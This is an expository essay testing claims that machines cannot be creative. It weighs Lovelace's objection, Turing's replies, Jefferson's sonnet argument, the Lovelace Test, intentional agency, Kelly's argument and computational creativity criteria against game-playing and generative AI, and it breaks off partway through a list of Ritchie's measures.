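# Claims that machines cannot be creative, tested against game-playing and generative AI

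## The claim, the systems and the meaning of creativity

People have argued over whether a machine can be creative since 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, could not originate anything. The argument has returned with programs that play chess and Go, programs that write text and make pictures, and now programs that help to prove theorems. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of that hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with the assistance of Anthropic's AI system Claude. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recounts that a fellow researcher told him at a social gathering six days later that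 AI is of course incapable of genuine creativity. The researcher said this was why nobody had ever heard of an AI coming up with a question on par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls the remark goalpost-moving.

The same researcher also dismissed the idea that any text or image by an AI could be even remotely creative. That is a different complaint. An AI might write a creative limerick and still never pose a great mathematical question. People who deny that machines are creative may mean any of four things:

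- Machines cannot produce creative things.
- Machines can produce things that look creative, but only by copying what people have made.
- Machines can produce new and valuable things of their own, but the process behind them is not creative.
- Machines are creative, but only in lesser ways than people.

### What would count against each claim

The claim that machines cannot produce creative things is factual, so a good counterexample would refute it. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist whose terms most of the later debate uses, thought the claim was already mistaken when she surveyed the field in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Her examples include a three-dimensional silicon chip that an AI program designed in the early 1980s. The chip earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person. She also cites the painter Harold Cohen's program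 AARON, whose pictures hung in major galleries. Cohen rated AARON a better colourist than himself, calling the program world-class and himself first-class.

Testing the charge of copying requires comparing a machine's output with its input. The psychologist Mark Runco makes a version of this charge in *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI Must Be Kept out* (2025). He writes that generative AI may produce something that looks new, but that it has "found it by searching pre-existing information" and has not created it. He also accepts that language models are not mere search engines, so it is unclear how literally he means "searching". A milder version, the recombination objection, holds that generative models only rearrange what people have already made. But people also rearrange existing material, and they are often called creative for it.

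Some objections to machine creativity concern the process rather than the product, so no painting or proof, however good, could overturn them. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, describes people who would not call a computer creative even if its music were valued as highly as Beethoven's Ninth. Some of them credit the programmer. Others point out that the machine is not conscious and has no preferences with which to judge its work, or they define art as communication between human beings. Many philosophers also hold that a creator must act on consciously held goals, a requirement that Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, call the intentional agency condition. Boden treats the dispute as a philosophical question with no conclusive argument on either side.

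The claim that machines are creative only in lesser ways requires a ranking of kinds of creativity, so it depends on how one defines creativity.

### Definitions

Psychologists mostly use the "standard definition" that Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in a 2012 article, under which something is creative if it is both original and effective. Some researchers prefer words such as "useful", "valuable", "fitting" or "appropriate to the task" to "effective". Originality alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of a meaningless string of letters, which may well be new but is still worthless, and quotes Immanuel Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense".

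In Boden's version, a creative idea or artefact must be new, surprising and valuable. The surprise criterion excludes some things that meet the other two. A competent variation on an existing painting, for example, could be new and pleasant to look at without surprising anyone. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares this criterion with patent law, where most systems require an invention to be useful and previously undisclosed, and separately require that it not be obvious.

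Boden says that nobody could list all the meanings of "valuable". Values differ between groups and change over time, so many disagreements about whether something is creative are really about whether it is valuable. She also distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. For example, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* might compare sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl has still done something imaginative, unless an adult had mentioned the key ideas to her.

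That last qualification is harder to check for a language model than for a person. A person's reading is limited, and people can often say what they have read. A model's training text includes a large part of the web, so a chatbot that compares sleep to knitting may well be drawing on Shakespeare. To call a model's idea psychologically new, one would have to know that neither the training text nor the user's prompt contained it.

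Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas come about.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Margaret Boden's everyday example is a newspaper cartoon that shows Ken Livingstone with a newt's crest and tail. Livingstone was the first elected mayor of London and was known to keep newts, so the combination is improbable but readers can see its point.

The other two kinds involve a conceptual space, the set of possibilities that a domain's rules and conventions allow. Tonal music and the sonnet are examples. Exploratory creativity finds new things inside such a space. A street artist in Leicester Square who draws a new caricature of each passing tourist is exploring a style, and may discover that it can catch the hint of a smile better than expected. Boden likens this to turning off the motorway on to a small road that was always on the map.

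Transformational creativity changes the rules of a way of thinking, so that people can have ideas that were impossible under the old rules. Boden compares it to re-routing a motorway so that drivers can do what they had always been told was impossible. Her best-known real case is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, which meant benzene could not be a ring. Kekulé proposed that the string could be closed, and, according to Boden, this opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry.

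These terms make the "lesser ways" claim fairly exact. Writing in April 2026, before the autumn's run of mathematical proofs, Franceschelli and Musolesi held that current AI agents manage combinational and exploratory creativity but cannot approach the transformational kind. They argue that a language model is a probabilistic model of human language, so its output stays within the space that people have already laid out. Letting an agent write its own software tools does not help, they say, because the same language model writes the tools. They allow one exception, for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern. That exception looks large, since developers now commonly train models for correct answers as well as for likely text.

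It is also unclear how much the claim denies machines. Boden thinks that even historically creative artists and scientists mostly explore, and that Mozart spent most of his time doing so. She also sees no clear line between exploring and transforming, because any rule change, however trivial, makes something possible that was not possible before. Somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial. Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that testing for transformation may be unsolvable, because an examiner would have to specify the new space in advance, which would itself be a transformational feat. They would instead wait for a machine to do something like invent an unprecedented artistic style or a new non-Euclidean geometry.

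The order of difficulty has also shifted. In 2009 Boden judged combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer, because no program had the everyday and cultural knowledge that makes a newt cartoon funny. By 2026 combination was one of the abilities that sceptics were ready to grant machines.

### Judging the product or the process

Many of these disagreements stem from two ways of applying the word "creative". People who hold the product view judge creativity by the output alone, while those who hold the process view also consider how the output came about. Franceschelli and Musolesi call these views functionalist and ontological, and conclude that AI agents show some creativity on the product view but lack key parts of it on the process view.

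The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of the process view with an example. Someone walking on a beach sees a captivating arrangement of stones and calls it creative, then learns that wind and waves moved the stones there by chance. The arrangement looks exactly as it did, but many people would no longer call it creative. Philosophers who hold the process view agree that creativity requires some special kind of process but disagree about which kind. The candidates include surprise, independence from a source, spontaneity and agency.

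The product view is practical because observers often have only the product and must infer the process from it. Runco, who favours the process view, uses the same point to warn that people can learn little for certain from a finished poem about how it was written. A strict product view is also harder to hold than it seems. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented the calculus, and Newton's work was creative even if Leibniz had it first, provided that Newton did not copy, which nobody can tell from the calculus itself. Anyone who accepts psychological novelty as the relevant kind is therefore already relying on one fact about the process, that the work was not copied.

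### The systems

AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built and which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, is the game-playing program that comes up most often in discussions of creativity. It contains two neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose numerical settings are adjusted by a training procedure. One network proposes promising moves, and the other estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 28.4 million moves from 160,000 games between people, and then on some 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search plays out possible continuations to the end of the game with sampled moves, and uses the results to correct its estimate of each candidate move. One setting makes the search try some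 moves that the first network does not recommend, which lets AlphaGo depart from its human examples. People supply the rules and the aim of winning, but the rules do not include the conventions of good play, so AlphaGo does not have to follow those conventions.

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities: p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁). Training adjusts the model's settings to make the text in a vast collection as probable as possible. A shorter round of training then gives the model a numerical reward for answers that people prefer or that are correct. To write, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities,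 appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Franceschelli and Musolesi explain that an agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model's output may include a command, for instance to search the web or run some code. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the next input and repeats until the model produces a final answer.

Pearson and colleagues class image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney as text-to-image diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in each. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, steering each step towards pictures that fit the user's written description. Different starting noise gives a different picture. The trained network stores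 numerical settings and has no library of pictures to cut and paste from, but it could still copy, because those settings may be enough to rebuild some of the pictures used in training.

### Goalpost shifts

A goalpost shift happens when a machine meets a stated criterion and someone then replaces that criterion with a different one. People mostly use the phrase as an accusation, but the definition leaves open whether a shift is justified. A critic may drop a criterion to protect a conclusion, or because they learned from the machine's success that the criterion never measured what anyone cared about.

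Runco's own case shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone is refining a definition of creativity or changing it to exclude machines. He co-wrote the article that people cite for the standard definition. Then Runco (2023), in *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity to Account for the Artificial Creativity of AI*, wrote that recent developments in AI "compel an update" to it. Of the additions he considered, he favoured authenticity and intentionality, which he thinks AI output lacks even when it is original and effective. Two years later he complained that other people were changing the definition to let AI in. In his defence, researchers had studied motivation and the finding of problems for decades before ChatGPT, and they had little need to include such things in a definition when only humans were candidates for the word "creative". But Runco recommended his two conditions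 as the most useful ones for distinguishing human creativity from the machine kind, so they can hardly serve as independent evidence that the two differ.

The idea behind the demand that an AI pose a great question, and not just answer one, is older than the remark to Häggström might suggest. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. The Riemann proof may have prompted the researcher to use this criterion, but Häggström does not report what standard he held before, so it is hard to say whether he changed it.

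The meaning of "proof" has been disputed in a similar way. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that the communities around Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument, certified the Riemann proof within a day. De Toffoli and Duede reply in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. This criterion needs an argument of its own unless mathematicians already meant this by "proof" before November 2026, in which case De Toffoli and Duede have spelled out an old criterion.

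## Arguments that a machine cannot originate anything

### Lovelace's objection

In 1842 Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of Babbage's Analytical Engine in French. Ada Lovelace's English translation came out the following year, with long notes of her own. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, begins the last of them, Note G, by warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she writes, and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers have made these remarks into a general argument:

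- A machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.
- To originate something is to produce it without anyone having known how to order it.
- So no machine can originate anything.

Lovelace did not write "only", but she probably meant something close to it, since she adds that the engine can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any truths. She still expected a lot from the engine. In Note A she speculates that it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in its terms. In Note F she stresses that nobody needs to work out a formula before the engine does. People need to know only the series of operations, and the engine might then reach results nobody could get by hand.

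"Know how to order" could mean knowing the result in advance, but then the argument starts from a premise that Lovelace herself denied. It could also mean knowing the steps. That premise was true of the Analytical Engine and is true of most ordinary software, but it is much less clearly true of machines that learn.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, answered that Lovelace had lacked evidence that a machine could think for itself, and that this was not evidence that none could. In one of two further replies, he reworded the objection as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he did his calculations in a hurry. His point was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences.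 Someone can know every axiom of a theory and none of its interesting theorems, so working out consequences can be a real achievement.

Turing's other reply concerns learning. He suggested writing a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of writing a program that imitates an adult mind. The machine would be taught partly with reward signals, which make the behaviour leading up to them more likely to recur. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Turing found it strange to say that machines only carry out orders that people know how to give. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines are the key to understanding Turing's answer to Lovelace.

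The reply about learning is the better of the two, and it still holds up well. The engineers who train a language model write the training procedure and choose the text, but they do not write the steps the trained model follows to get from a question to an answer, and mostly they could not say what those steps are. By setting up the training, they "ordered" the answer only in the sense that a school orders its pupils' essays. Turing made the same comparison when he asked who could be certain that their own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

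Turing's reply about surprise is easier to challenge. In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, Delacroix (2021) points out that a rainbow may surprise her without having originated anything, while a friend's original theorem may not surprise her at all. Surprise is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for originating something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci called Turing's response "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, because computers mostly surprise us when we have been careless or not clever enough.

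Delacroix is right about surprise, but her account of originating is harder to accept. She thinks originating something requires an effort to interpret the expectations people share, so as to challenge them while remaining intelligible. She discusses AlphaGo's move 37, which no expert had anticipated and which made experts rethink the game. In her view, the experts did the originating because they saw what the move meant, whereas AlphaGo only picked one of the many moves the known rules allow. But human players also pick from the moves the rules allow, and her friend's theorem presumably follows from axioms other mathematicians know. If the friend originated something and AlphaGo did not, the difference must lie in the interpretive effort, not in how the theorem or the move relates to the rules.

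Turing expected this kind of response, predicting that critics would attribute the surprises machines gave him to a "creative mental act" of his own. He replied that appreciating a surprise from any source, including another person, takes such an act. He also noted that this argument leads away from surprise and back to consciousness.

Lovelace's objection does not apply to evolution, because nobody gives evolution orders. Whether it applies to people is harder to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biology and genetic inheritance constrain people, perhaps in just the way that a program constrains a computer. One difference is that engineers choose what to reward in a machine, whereas nobody chose a person's genes so that the person would produce theorems. The encyclopedia also observes that people originate something in nearly every conversation, since they produce new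 sentences that suit the circumstances, but it leaves open whether a computer could do this. Chatbots now do it constantly, so the objection is false in this modest sense. People still usually choose the problems machines work on, but this reflects how machines are used at present and could change.

### Jefferson's sonnet

The neurologist Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) said in *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture that Turing quotes at length, that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. He thought it would be easy to build a machine that signalled pleasure or grief, but that no mechanism could feel them. As an argument about creativity, this amounts to the claim that creative work has to come from feelings and machines have none, so a machine's sonnet is not creative,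 however good it is.

Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and likewise the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Because this view makes communication difficult, people have adopted "the polite convention that everyone thinks". For machines, he proposed something like an oral examination. He imagined an examiner asking the sonnet's writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer answers that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the writer explains that nobody would take that as a compliment. If a machine could consistently answer like this, Turing did not think Jefferson would still call its answers "an easy contrivance".

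*Can Machines Think*, an early philosophical article, considers a machine that says it has toothache or enjoys strawberries and cream. It says that such statements express "a privacy of experience which we refuse to attribute to machines", and that we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. Turing's examination can rule out a recording, because a recording cannot answer a question that nobody foresaw, but it does not address the refusal to attribute private experience to machines.

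Language models can now hold the conversation that Turing imagined. He expected most people who argued from consciousness to abandon the argument rather than accept that they could not know whether other people think. This does not seem to have happened. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which most people in the United States did not believe AI to be conscious. These people can consistently believe that other people have feelings, because they can base that belief on similar bodies, brains and histories as well as on talk. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing would probably talk fluently about feelings whether or not it had any, so its talk is weaker evidence of feelings than the same words from a person.

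Turing's reply therefore does not remove Jefferson's doubt about machine feelings, but the doubt does not prove that machines lack them. Even proof would not settle whether machines can be creative, because the argument also assumes that creative work has to come from feelings. Anyone who calls evolution creative has already rejected that assumption, and it is not obviously true of people either. An engineer may think of a clever valve while having no particular feelings about valves, and most of us would still call the idea creative.

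A trained poet and a brain both meet Jefferson's condition, but he needed a reason to think that a brain can feel and a mechanism cannot. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, a set of notes on a discussion that included Jefferson and Turing, records Jefferson accepting that the respiratory system is mechanical but not that the mind is. This restates his position without defending it. The two men stayed on good terms. In 1960 Jefferson recalled Turing once telling him that a machine might not write a sonnet Jefferson could understand, but that it would soon write one that another computer might enjoy.

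### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's idea into something one could check. They complained that Turing's test, in which a machine passes if it can imitate a person in conversation, rewards programmers who trick the judges. In their test the important relation is between a system, its output and the person who designed it. Roughly, the designer must be unable to account for how the system produced the output. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions. An artificial agent *a*, designed by *h*, passes if and only if:

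- *a* outputs *o*;
- *a* can repeat the processes that led to *o*, which rules out a chance hardware fault; and
- neither *h* nor anyone with the same knowledge and resources can explain how *a* produced *o*.

The test yields an argument against machine creativity only if one adds that designers can always explain what their systems do. Riedl reports this as a criticism of the test, which would be unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build the agent could, given enough time, also explain its output. Even a learning system would fail, because its designer could work out what data it must have needed.

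Whether a large neural network passes the test depends almost entirely on what counts as explaining its output. If a full record of the computation is enough, no digital program will ever pass, because engineers can log every multiplication between a prompt and an answer, and can reproduce the same text by fixing the random draws. The test applies only to artificial agents, but if it were extended to people, a complete physical account of a poet's brain would show that the poet had never originated anything, which seems wrong.

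If an explanation has to be one a person can follow, such as a reasonably short account of why the network produced this output and not another, engineers can seldom give one for a large network. Large networks would then pass the test routinely, even when they write a dull limerick or misidentify a dog. The conditions, as Riedl gives them, do not require the output to be new or good, so a great deal of poor output would pass.

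The mention of the designer's knowledge and resources suggests a reading in between, that the explanation must be within the designer's reach at the time. But the test would then measure how much the designers know, so a poem could stop being original because researchers had got better at working out what happens inside networks, even though neither the poem nor the network had changed.

Two smaller difficulties have better answers. A language model may never produce the same poem twice, but the condition requires only that the agent can repeat the process, which the model can do. It is also unclear who "designed" a trained network. Abramson prefers "created", because people who design something typically intend it to behave in a certain way. "Created" suits neural networks, since engineers design the training that produces the network.

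The test does give a sensible answer in at least one kind of case. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from watching it. Outsiders could not predict the replies, but Turing could presumably explain every one, so the program rightly fails the test. So does a program that prints out a plot its programmer stored in it. The test reflects a reasonable worry that the merits of a machine's work may come from something a person put in. But checking this requires comparing the output with what went in, since the designer's bafflement is a poor guide.

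### Accident, praise and intention

The intentional agency condition has two main arguments behind it. The best known comes from the philosopher Berys Gaut, whose example Pearson and colleagues quote. Someone walking through a studio accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill on to a canvas and happen to make a beautiful and original picture. The person has not been creative, Gaut says, since the painting was "purely the product of luck". He takes the same view of a tree that grows an elegant canopy of leaves, because a tree has no beliefs or desires and so is not acting at all. One can set the argument out like this:

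- Whoever spills the paint is not creative.
- This is because they did not consciously intend to make the picture.
- Generative AI does not consciously intend to make anything.
- So generative AI is not creative.

Nearly everyone agrees that a person who accidentally spills paint and produces a fine picture has not been creative. It is more doubtful that the lack of intention explains why, because the person also lacks other things, such as the ability to do it again. If they knocked over paints every week and a fine new picture resulted each time, most people would start to suspect that something other than luck was involved.

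Peter Langland-Hassan, another philosopher, uses this gap to argue that both machines and people can produce results that are neither intended nor lucky. In a passage that Pearson and colleagues quote, he compares a neural network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. The guitar intends nothing, but its strings harmonise when someone strums it because of how it is tuned. Training tunes a network in a similar way. Genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young, so his songs may come out of his subconscious without being flukes.

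Pearson and colleagues think that this is on the right track but incomplete. A single good output could still be a fluke even if it came from a tuned system, and a system that produced the same good thing over and over would be tuned without being creative. They propose instead that when we call something creative we are inferring that it has an ability. It must be organised in such a way that it has produced something new and valuable and could do so again, and not merely at random. Several kinds of evidence support the inference:

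- it has done it repeatedly;
- its behaviour is neither rigidly predictable nor random;
- it states an intention beforehand, or can explain its choices afterwards;
- somebody designed it to do this sort of thing;
- it adapts when it meets an obstacle.

None of these is necessary. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but people know that she planned it carefully and made many smaller creative decisions in writing it, so they can reasonably infer that she could have written another. On this account, intentions matter as evidence of ability, which would explain why people give them so much weight when judging one another.

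This is a good answer to the spilled paint, but clouds pose a problem for it. They repeatedly produce new and pretty snowflakes by a process that is neither rigidly predictable nor purely random, yet few people would say that a cloud has creative ability. Pearson and colleagues can exclude clouds because they reserve the word "agent" for systems that pursue goals, but then their account depends heavily on goals. They may also struggle to include evolution, since they want to allow that people call it creative while describing it as a blind process. So part of Gaut's condition seems to survive in a weaker form, which requires a creative system to be directed at something, even if it is not conscious of it.

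The other argument, from Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes, is that it makes no sense to call AI systems creative, because they are not responsible for what they do. To call someone creative is to praise them, and Paul and Stokes write that "praise is not appropriately given to subjects who lack responsibility for their actions". They add that someone who called a sunset creative would seem to be talking nonsense.

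Langland-Hassan replies that praise is only a habit. We like to praise artists, and praising a fluke is pointless, but nothing in the meaning of "creative" requires praise. Pearson and colleagues want to keep a link between creativity and approval. We approve of an ability that tends to give us valuable new things, and for people this approval usually takes the form of praise. Approval alone does not require responsibility. People call a knife excellent without crediting the knife. They also speak of creative torture devices, presumably without morally praising the inventor. If Paul and Stokes mean the kind of credit that an artist deserves for a life's work, they may well be right that a machine deserves none, but this leaves open whether the machine produced something creative.

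Runco calls what AI does "pseudo-creativity". In the passages that Pearson and colleagues discuss, he holds that it makes no sense to believe that machines have intentions, though people may attribute intentions to them. Some people may make that mistake, but Langland-Hassan and others call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions. Pearson and colleagues add that authors and journalists increasingly write of "creative AI", and that a theory of creativity should be able to explain this. I would not put much weight on usage alone, since many people can misuse a word.

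One could also attribute the intentions to the programmers, the people who chose the training data or the user who typed the prompt. Pearson and colleagues answer that none of these people can foresee with any accuracy what the system will make. This answer works well for a one-line prompt, but less well for an artist who trains a small model on their own drawings, as Pearson and colleagues concede, or for someone who spends a week rewriting prompts and throwing away hundreds of pictures.

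Human artists may not meet the condition either. Boden and Langland-Hassan both argue that artists often work without a clear idea of what they are making and cannot explain afterwards how they did it. A defender of the condition can reply that the artist still intended to make something and chose to keep the result, but this lowers the standard considerably. Current AI agents also write out a plan, carry it out and discard drafts that do not fit, so they might lack only consciousness. Tom McClelland, whom Pearson and colleagues cite, observes that an advocate of machine creativity can then deny that agency requires consciousness, and that the result is a stalemate.

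### Kelly on who can change the standards

The philosopher Sean Kelly locates the obstacle outside the machine, in the community that judges its work. His argument appears in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019). His main example is Arnold Schoenberg, who abandoned conventional tonality. A concert that Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot, but composers later took up his techniques in film scores, musicals and jazz. Kelly's reasoning is roughly this:

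- The highest kind of creativity changes a community's standards for what is good.
- A community can properly accept such a change only if it can see the work as expressing a vision of how the world should be.
- Nobody who knows that a work came from an algorithm can properly see it that way.
- So a machine cannot have the highest kind of creativity.

Kelly concedes that one could easily build a program that alters its own rules of composition and produces music as strange to us as Schoenberg's was to his audience. He calls AlphaGo creative "in some important sense", but regards Go as a "toy domain", because a strategy is good if and only if it wins, and no player can change that. He even allows that people might one day treat machines as creative geniuses, but writes that if they do, it will be because "we will have denigrated ourselves".

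This last concession causes trouble for Kelly, who starts from the idea that an innovation counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it. If a community accepted a machine's innovation, he would say that the community had made a mistake. So he cares about whether the community would be right to accept the innovation, rather than whether it does, and this depends on his claim that an algorithm's output cannot express a vision of human good.

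If an unknown composer's pieces circulated for twenty years and changed what audiences hear as music, and people then discovered that a program had written them, our standards for judging music would already have changed. Kelly could still say that the audience had misread the pieces, but he could no longer say, as he does, that a machine cannot change those standards.

Kelly also argues too quickly that the audience would be mistaken. He compares the algorithm to a monkey that types out *Othello* by accident, and speaks of output that is "merely the result of some arbitrary act or algorithmic formalism". But arbitrary acts and algorithms are very different, as Langland-Hassan's guitar example shows. And if human brains also work by computation, the argument would deny creativity to Schoenberg. Kelly rejects that view of the brain, and says that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person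 would be human in the relevant way, but someone who accepts the computational view has no reason to agree with him. On Kelly's account, evolution lacks the highest kind of creativity, however many new forms it has produced, because it has no vision of the good.

Kelly also argues that if mathematicians can understand a machine's proof, the machine has not massively surpassed them, and if they cannot, it does not count as a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone. De Toffoli and Duede make the same type of complaint about the Riemann proof. The weak point is the assumption that a machine whose proofs we can understand cannot be far ahead of us. A proof, like the solution to a hard puzzle, can be much easier to follow than to find. A machine that found a hundred deep and readable proofs a day would massively surpass every living mathematician.

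In the same passage, Kelly allows that a machine might count as a creative mathematician if it solved an extremely important open problem with a clever proof that experts could check. He would still rank it below Emmy Noether or Alexander Grothendieck, who introduced new forms of reasoning and convinced others that these mattered. So he claims that machines can be creative in mathematics only in a lesser way. This claim can be tested, because a machine could introduce a new form of reasoning that mathematicians come to use.

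### Which arguments a performance could refute

Most of these arguments have one version that a machine could refute by what it does and another that nothing a machine does could refute. People often switch between them without noticing.

| Argument | Version that a performance could refute | Version that no performance could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace | A machine never produces anything that people did not know how to obtain | Whatever a machine produces, the credit belongs to those who set it up |
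| Jefferson | A machine cannot discuss its own sonnet as an author would | A machine has no feelings, whatever it writes or says |
| Lovelace Test | Designers can always give a short account of why a system produced its output | Designers can always explain an output, because a record of the computation counts |
| Intentional agency | A machine's successes are flukes that it cannot repeat | A machine has no conscious intentions, however reliable it is |
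| Kelly | No machine will change a community's standards | A community that let a machine change its standards would be wrong |

The versions in the middle column are predictions. Learning systems have already refuted Lovelace's and Jefferson's, and any model that writes good new limericks on request refutes the prediction about flukes. The prediction about designers fails for most large networks because their designers cannot explain the output, whatever its quality. Kelly's prediction remains open in the arts.

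The versions in the right-hand column could all be true, but machines' failures are not evidence for any of them. If no sonnet could show that a machine feels something, a bad sonnet does not show that it feels nothing. Defenders of such a view can only argue for its premise directly, for instance by giving a theory of consciousness on which computers lack it, or by explaining why creativity should require consciousness.

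Turing listed things that people said a machine would never do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience and doing "something really new". He thought people mostly based such claims on the machines of the day, which were ugly and each suited to one narrow purpose. This is ordinary inductive reasoning, so new machines can overturn its conclusions. But he also found that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things made little impression, because people felt that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". He concluded that many of the objections were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness.

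## Criteria that creativity researchers have proposed for machines

Researchers in computational creativity build programs that write poems, tell jokes, paint or improvise jazz. They need some way to tell whether a program is creative, or at least more creative than the last version. But *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) reviewed 75 papers that presented a program as creative and found that only a third had evaluated how creative it was. The researchers who did propose criteria disagreed about what an evaluator should look at.

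### Searching for artefacts and searching for rules

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to make Boden's distinction between exploring and transforming a conceptual space precise enough to apply to a program. His framework has four main parts:

- a universe, U, of every possible artefact, finished or unfinished, including an empty one;
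- rules, R, that pick out the accepted artefacts, which together form the conceptual space;
- a traversal strategy, T, by which a particular creator gets from some artefacts to others;
- an evaluation function, E, that rates how good an artefact is.

Boden treated the rules and the strategy as one thing. Wiggins separates them because two people can work under the same rules with very different techniques. An expert organist can harmonise a hymn tune in the style of J. S. Bach at first sight, while a beginner following the same rules struggles to do it at all.

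To apply the framework, an analyst compares three subsets of U: the artefacts that R accepts, those that T can reach from the empty artefact, and those that E rates highly. If T reaches nothing valuable, the program is searching the wrong part of U, and the usual remedy is to change T. If R accepts nothing valuable, R or E has to change. T may also reach artefacts that R does not accept. Wiggins calls this "aberration", and he chose the unflattering name because people often greet new artistic styles with hostility. If some of the aberrant artefacts are valuable, that is a reason to change R to accept them.

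Because rules can be written in a formal language, a program can also search the universe of possible rule sets. On this account, transformational creativity is exploration applied to sets of rules instead of artefacts. A change of rules is valuable if it admits at least one new artefact that scores highly under E. Kekulé's benzene ring fits this account well because the rules changed but the standard for a good theory, whether it explained the chemical data, stayed the same.

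The formalism makes transformation look less special than Boden suggested. If new rules allow everything the old rules did plus one more melody, the space has changed, but the change is worth no more than that melody. A superb melody that the old rules allowed but nobody could find might be a greater achievement. Wiggins adds that outsiders often could not tell from the result whether a creator changed the rules, changed technique or just searched well. Anyone who claims that a machine has transformed a space must therefore say what the old rules were. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, was legal, so it broke the rules only if R includes the conventions of expert play.

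The framework has two gaps. It mostly holds E fixed, and Wiggins leaves changes in E to future work, so it omits the case that interests Kelly most, in which Schoenberg's listeners eventually changed their standards. Wiggins also holds that a creator must be "in some sense aware" of its rules to transform them, and that a happy accident does not count. But searching over rules seems to require only that a program can represent and alter its rules, which is much less than the self-awareness people attribute to artists. It is also unclear how to apply the condition to a language model. Training changes the model's strategy for producing text, but a separate program does the training, so whether the condition is met depends on whether that program counts as part of the system.

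### Measuring the output

*Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) lists 18 criteria that an evaluator can calculate from a program's outputs and ratings of them, usually by human judges. The judges rate each output from 0 to 1 for typicality and for value. Typicality is how far the output is an example of the intended kind of thing, such as a joke. Value is how good an example it is, such as how funny the joke is. Typicality was worth measuring because the programs of the time often failed to produce anything that people would recognise as a joke or a poem.

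Ritchie's criteria assess originality indirectly, in two ways. An output with low typicality departs from the norms of its genre. An output is also new, in a more local sense, if it lies outside the inspiring set. This set contains the known examples that guided the program's construction, such as a database of songs or the poems the programmer had in mind. It plays the role of a person's prior knowledge, so Ritchie is measuring psychological rather than historical creativity. Boden also thinks researchers should focus on psychological creativity. She compares this to tennis, where one must understand how ordinary people play on municipal courts before one can understand how Wimbledon champions play.

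Let O be the set of outputs and I the inspiring set. Let γ be the lowest value that counts as good, and β the highest typicality that counts as untypical. Three of the ratios are then:

- good outputs as a share of all outputs: |{x ∈ O : val(x) ≥ γ}| / |O|
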